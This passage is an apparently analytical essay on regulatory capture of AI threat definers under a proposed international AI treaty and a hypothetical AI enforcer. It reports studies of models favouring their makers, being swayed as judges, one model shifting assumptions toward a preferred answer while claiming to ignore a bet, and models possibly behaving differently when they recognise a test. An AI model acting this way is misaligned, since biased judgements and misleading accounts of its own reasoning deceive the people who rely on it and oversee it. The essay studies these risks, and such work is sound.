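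1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A refusal at one point might make people at the others more wary, so the company's real chance of success could be lower. But even if four points were perfectly protected, the company could still try the fifth.

### What states and companies could offer

Stigler's theory applies only if the people who define threats want something that outsiders can give or withhold. The treaty's officials don't face voters, but the head of the technical body depends on two governments for the job and the budget. Either government could block a second term. Companies would probably work through these governments, as American bankers reportedly did in 1998 to try to stop a regulator's plan for derivatives.

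A government may have more influence through its membership in the treaty than through its money. Any country can leave with 12 months' notice, although it must then give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. The treaty would probably collapse if the United States or China left, so a threat by either to leave could be strong leverage for an exemption.

Rivalry between the two governments would offer some protection, as rivalry between opposing groups does in Becker's model. The United States has little reason to approve an exemption that helps only a Chinese company. But two governments can trade favours more easily than 190 can. Suppose, with invented figures, that each wants an exemption worth 10 billion dollars to itself, which would cost the other 4 billion in added risk. If they approve both exemptions, each gains 10 − 4 = 6 billion. Other countries would also bear some of the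 risk, but they have no vote.

The two governments might also agree to keep newcomers out. The treaty bans new training above the limit but lets companies keep running models they trained earlier, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. A new company could not lawfully train a competitor of the same scale. This resembles the control of entry that Stigler described, although established companies would also lose the chance to build better models, and newcomers could use any older models that their developers had released. Scher and colleagues chose the rule for safety, and there is no sign that a company asked for it, but an established company could have a commercial reason to defend it.

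With an AI enforcer, most of this bargaining would probably happen before the launch, when someone has to supply the money and chips and persuade governments to accept the enforcer. The suppliers could ask for a threat definition that favours them in return. After the launch, an enforcer that controlled its own chips and electricity might need nothing from anyone. Any human definers would still be open to influence if they depended on governments for their jobs or budget.

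### Who would have the information

Before the launch, definers would depend heavily on AI companies for information, because the companies know the newest systems best. The treaty is meant to reduce this dependence. Developers must hand over their code and data before a large training run, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can repeat some of the computing to check the developer's description of it, and must share everything it learns with both governments. A company that wanted to suppress evidence, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would therefore have to silence two rival governments as well as the technical body. The treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers.

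An enforcer with worldwide surveillance could reverse the companies' information advantage, since it might know more about a laboratory's experiments than the laboratory's own managers. But surveillance can't show what a model will do before anyone has trained it, so the people who invented a new training method would probably still know most about its dangers.

Human definers would then depend on the enforcer for information. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the enforcer would be the agency and the council would be Congress, but a reward for disclosure would not influence an enforcer that wanted nothing. Even an honest enforcer would have to choose which of its observations to report, and the council would be even less able to read them all than Wagner's overloaded officials. A second AI system built by other people could check that choice, but a rule against rival AI systems might prohibit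 such a system.

### Jobs and beliefs in a small profession

The prospect of an industry job can influence definers only if a lawful industry remains to hire them. Under the treaty, companies could still run older models, make chips and develop medical or driving systems. They would presumably value people who knew the rules. The article that creates the technical body limits its head to two terms but does not restrict its officials' later jobs. Since there are few large AI companies, officials could easily guess who might hire them, as patent examiners can.

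The treaty would let inspectors track the jobs of people who used to do prohibited research, partly to find secret projects. Its commentary cites a programme that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work after the Cold War. If an enforcer banned the whole field, no AI company could offer threat definers jobs, but career interests would remain. If the ban ended, former AI researchers might get their old profession back, while the definers might lose their jobs. The research on revolving doors doesn't show which interest would be stronger.

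Shared beliefs may influence the threat definer more than industry jobs do, because few people understand the most advanced systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and say it is commonly believed that only a few hundred of them are critical. Most people qualified to define threats would come from this group or would have studied and worked with its members.

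Experts from the same research community as AI developers don't necessarily sympathize with the companies. MIRI worked on technical AI safety and on building that field before it turned to policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its staff know the developers' field well but fear superintelligence would cause human extinction. If they staffed the technical body, it would presumably be more likely to ban something harmless than to miss a danger.

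Developers and their critics can also make the same mistake. Many rules for advanced AI have judged a model's danger by properties such as the computing needed to train it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that many thresholds based on such properties would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. The treaty limits some further training, but a different method might need much less computing. The definers could overlook such a method without anyone influencing them, just as California's electricity regulators misunderstood their market before any seller took advantage.

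### Whether an AI interpreter would favour its makers

An AI interpreter wouldn't need a job or a place in society, but its training could still bias it towards the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable the answers were. The study allowed for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable in general.

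On their scale, 0 means that a company's models treat it like any other company, and 1 would mean that they gave only favourable answers about it and only unfavourable ones about the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism, so training doesn't inevitably produce it.

Finke and Casper couldn't determine the cause of the bias. A company might train its models to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. A model might also develop the bias for its own purposes. An accidental bias would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, although the company would still benefit.

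In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a bias that could directly affect how an enforcer applies a threshold. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the answer would settle a bet. In one version, a good cause would receive money if the estimate was 40 million or less, and a bad cause would receive it if the estimate was higher. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly claiming to ignore the bet. An enforcer estimating a project's danger might similarly adjust its assumptions until it got the answer it preferred, and its written reasoning might not reveal this.

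Models' answers also sometimes favored the company that made them. Claude models rated a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the investment was in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly biased against Google.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether models show favouritism when they judge other models' work. Finke and Casper found none among the models that scored the answers, but these models weren't told who had written them. Betley and colleagues gave AI agents answers that had all come from one model, with false labels that attributed them to different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled with the name of an old Claude model than to those labelled with the name of an old OpenAI model. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one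 of two sets of answers. An instruction to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's, so hiding the names would probably be safer.

A model's loyalty may also depend on who it thinks it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company linked to whichever identity they were assigned, even when both the model and the company were fictional. An enforcer that believed it belonged to no company might be more impartial, but this is a guess.

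### Whether companies could persuade it

An enforcer that listened to objections could correct its mistakes, but companies might also talk it into new ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether advocates could sway AI judges, using 15 real cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with different settings) decided who should win. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate that had no effect on the judge should have won about half the time.

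The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to just over 90 per cent. The stronger advocates kept most of their advantage when every advocate had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content. Large proprietary models were harder to sway than most other judges, and the stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 per cent of cases before them on average. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can also appear hard to persuade because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

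If an enforcer had the same weakness, AI companies would be well placed to exploit it, because they build the best advocates. A campaign group might have to hire its advocate from a company it was arguing against. The enforcer could give both sides equally good advocates, but it would also have to hear from people who didn't yet know a definition affected them.

Persuasion also sways AI judges when an answer is definitely wrong. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 judges tended to score incorrect maths solutions higher when the solutions contained persuasive language. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, raised its scores by up to 4.2 per cent. Filtering out manipulative language might not solve this, because *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgements about images about as much as deliberate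 persuasion did.

These experiments show that AI judges can be partial and too easily persuaded, but they are weak evidence of how large the problem would be in an enforcer. The models had no real power, many of the tasks were artificial and some of the effects were small. A much more capable system might be less biased, and in Finke and Casper's study the newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism. However, newer models may also be better at recognising a test, so they might behave worse outside one.

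Even a small bias could matter close to a threshold. If an enforcer underestimated the danger of its maker's projects by 5 per cent, every copy of it would still stop a project at twice the limit but would allow one that was 3 per cent over.

On the other hand, researchers can test an AI interpreter in ways they can't test an official. They could give it the same case a thousand times and change only the name of the company. This wouldn't work with a patent examiner, who would remember the application. Researchers would have to run the tests before the launch, unless the enforcer allowed people to correct it afterwards.

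### The effects of having only one definer

Much of the best evidence of bias, including that on German banks and patent examiners, comes from comparisons. If a single body defined danger for the whole world, nobody could compare its definitions with another working regulator's. Investigators could still compare how it treated different companies, but they would miss a bias that favoured the whole industry.

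A single definer nevertheless has a strong advantage against some dangers. Suppose that 50 countries each decide whether to ban a technology, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting the answer wrong. If one careless country is enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them fails to ban it is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A single definer would miss the danger only 10 per cent of the time. Bostrom is concerned about this kind of danger, and it makes competition between definers look reckless.

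If the technology is harmless, the comparison is much less favourable to a single definer. About five of the 50 countries would ban it needlessly, and people there could see that it did no damage in the other 45. A single definer would have a 10 per cent chance of banning it everywhere, and then nobody would see what it could do. Real countries copy one another, so their mistakes are not independent and the difference is smaller than these figures suggest.

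Strict enforcement of a mistaken ban also prevents people from collecting the evidence against it. The treaty's technical body can test permitted models and may discover that its limit is too loose. It is less likely to discover that the limit is too strict, because developers are not allowed to train the models that would show this. Exemptions for safety research could provide some of this evidence, if the technical body were willing to grant them.

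Under the treaty, a government that suspected another country of breaking the limit would have to decide whether the danger justified attacking a data centre, and might conclude that it didn't. But a perfectly faithful AI enforcer would simply act on the definition it had. Its designers could tell it to wait for human approval in doubtful cases, but those humans would then be part of the threat definer and subject to the same pressures.

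Ball instead proposes that a government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits. The bodies would compete, so people could compare their methods. Ball includes safeguards to stop the bodies from competing by being lenient, and the record of the Office of Thrift Supervision suggests they would need them.

For dangers where one mistake could be catastrophic, a safer compromise might be to have several independent bodies publish definitions while only one definition was binding. Companies couldn't choose the most lenient body, and the public could see where the official definition differed from the others. The treaty takes a similar approach to facts, since the United States and China each check compliance separately, but not to definitions.

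### Whether an honest enforcer moves pressure to its definitions

If companies can't influence an enforcer, they might put more effort into influencing the people who write its definitions. A simple calculation supports this idea. Suppose that obeying a rule in full would cost a company C dollars a year, but enforcement is lax and the company has to obey only a share q of it. An exemption is then worth

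q × C

If C is 100 million dollars and q is 0.4, the exemption is worth 40 million. With perfect enforcement, q rises to 1 and the exemption is worth 100 million. The company would therefore have more reason to seek an exemption even if it had never bribed an inspector.

But companies can't necessarily get an exemption just because it is worth more. The best reason to doubt the claim is that definitions may be much harder to influence than inspectors. A friendly inspector helps one company in private, but a looser definition usually helps the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Changing the definition might also require public approval from two rival governments. Some of the effort that companies now spend on influencing inspectors might therefore disappear.

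The objection is stronger if nobody can change the definitions after the launch. Companies founded a century later would have nobody to lobby, and would have come too late to lobby the original designers. Yudkowsky's Sysop would choose its own prohibitions, so its designers would have little to offer lobbyists even at the start.

However, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so each would gain a large share of the benefit from a looser definition. An exemption could benefit one company alone. Permanent definitions would prevent later lobbying but also later corrections, such as lowering a computing limit as methods improved. A Sysop that could revise its own rules could make those corrections, but the experiments on language models give some reason to worry about what it might have learned from its builders.

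Perfect enforcement would make favourable definitions more valuable to companies, but it might not increase their total influence. That would depend largely on whether anyone could exempt individual companies after the enforcer launched, because a company could lobby for its own exemption without needing others to share the cost, and would avoid the publicity of a general change to the definition.
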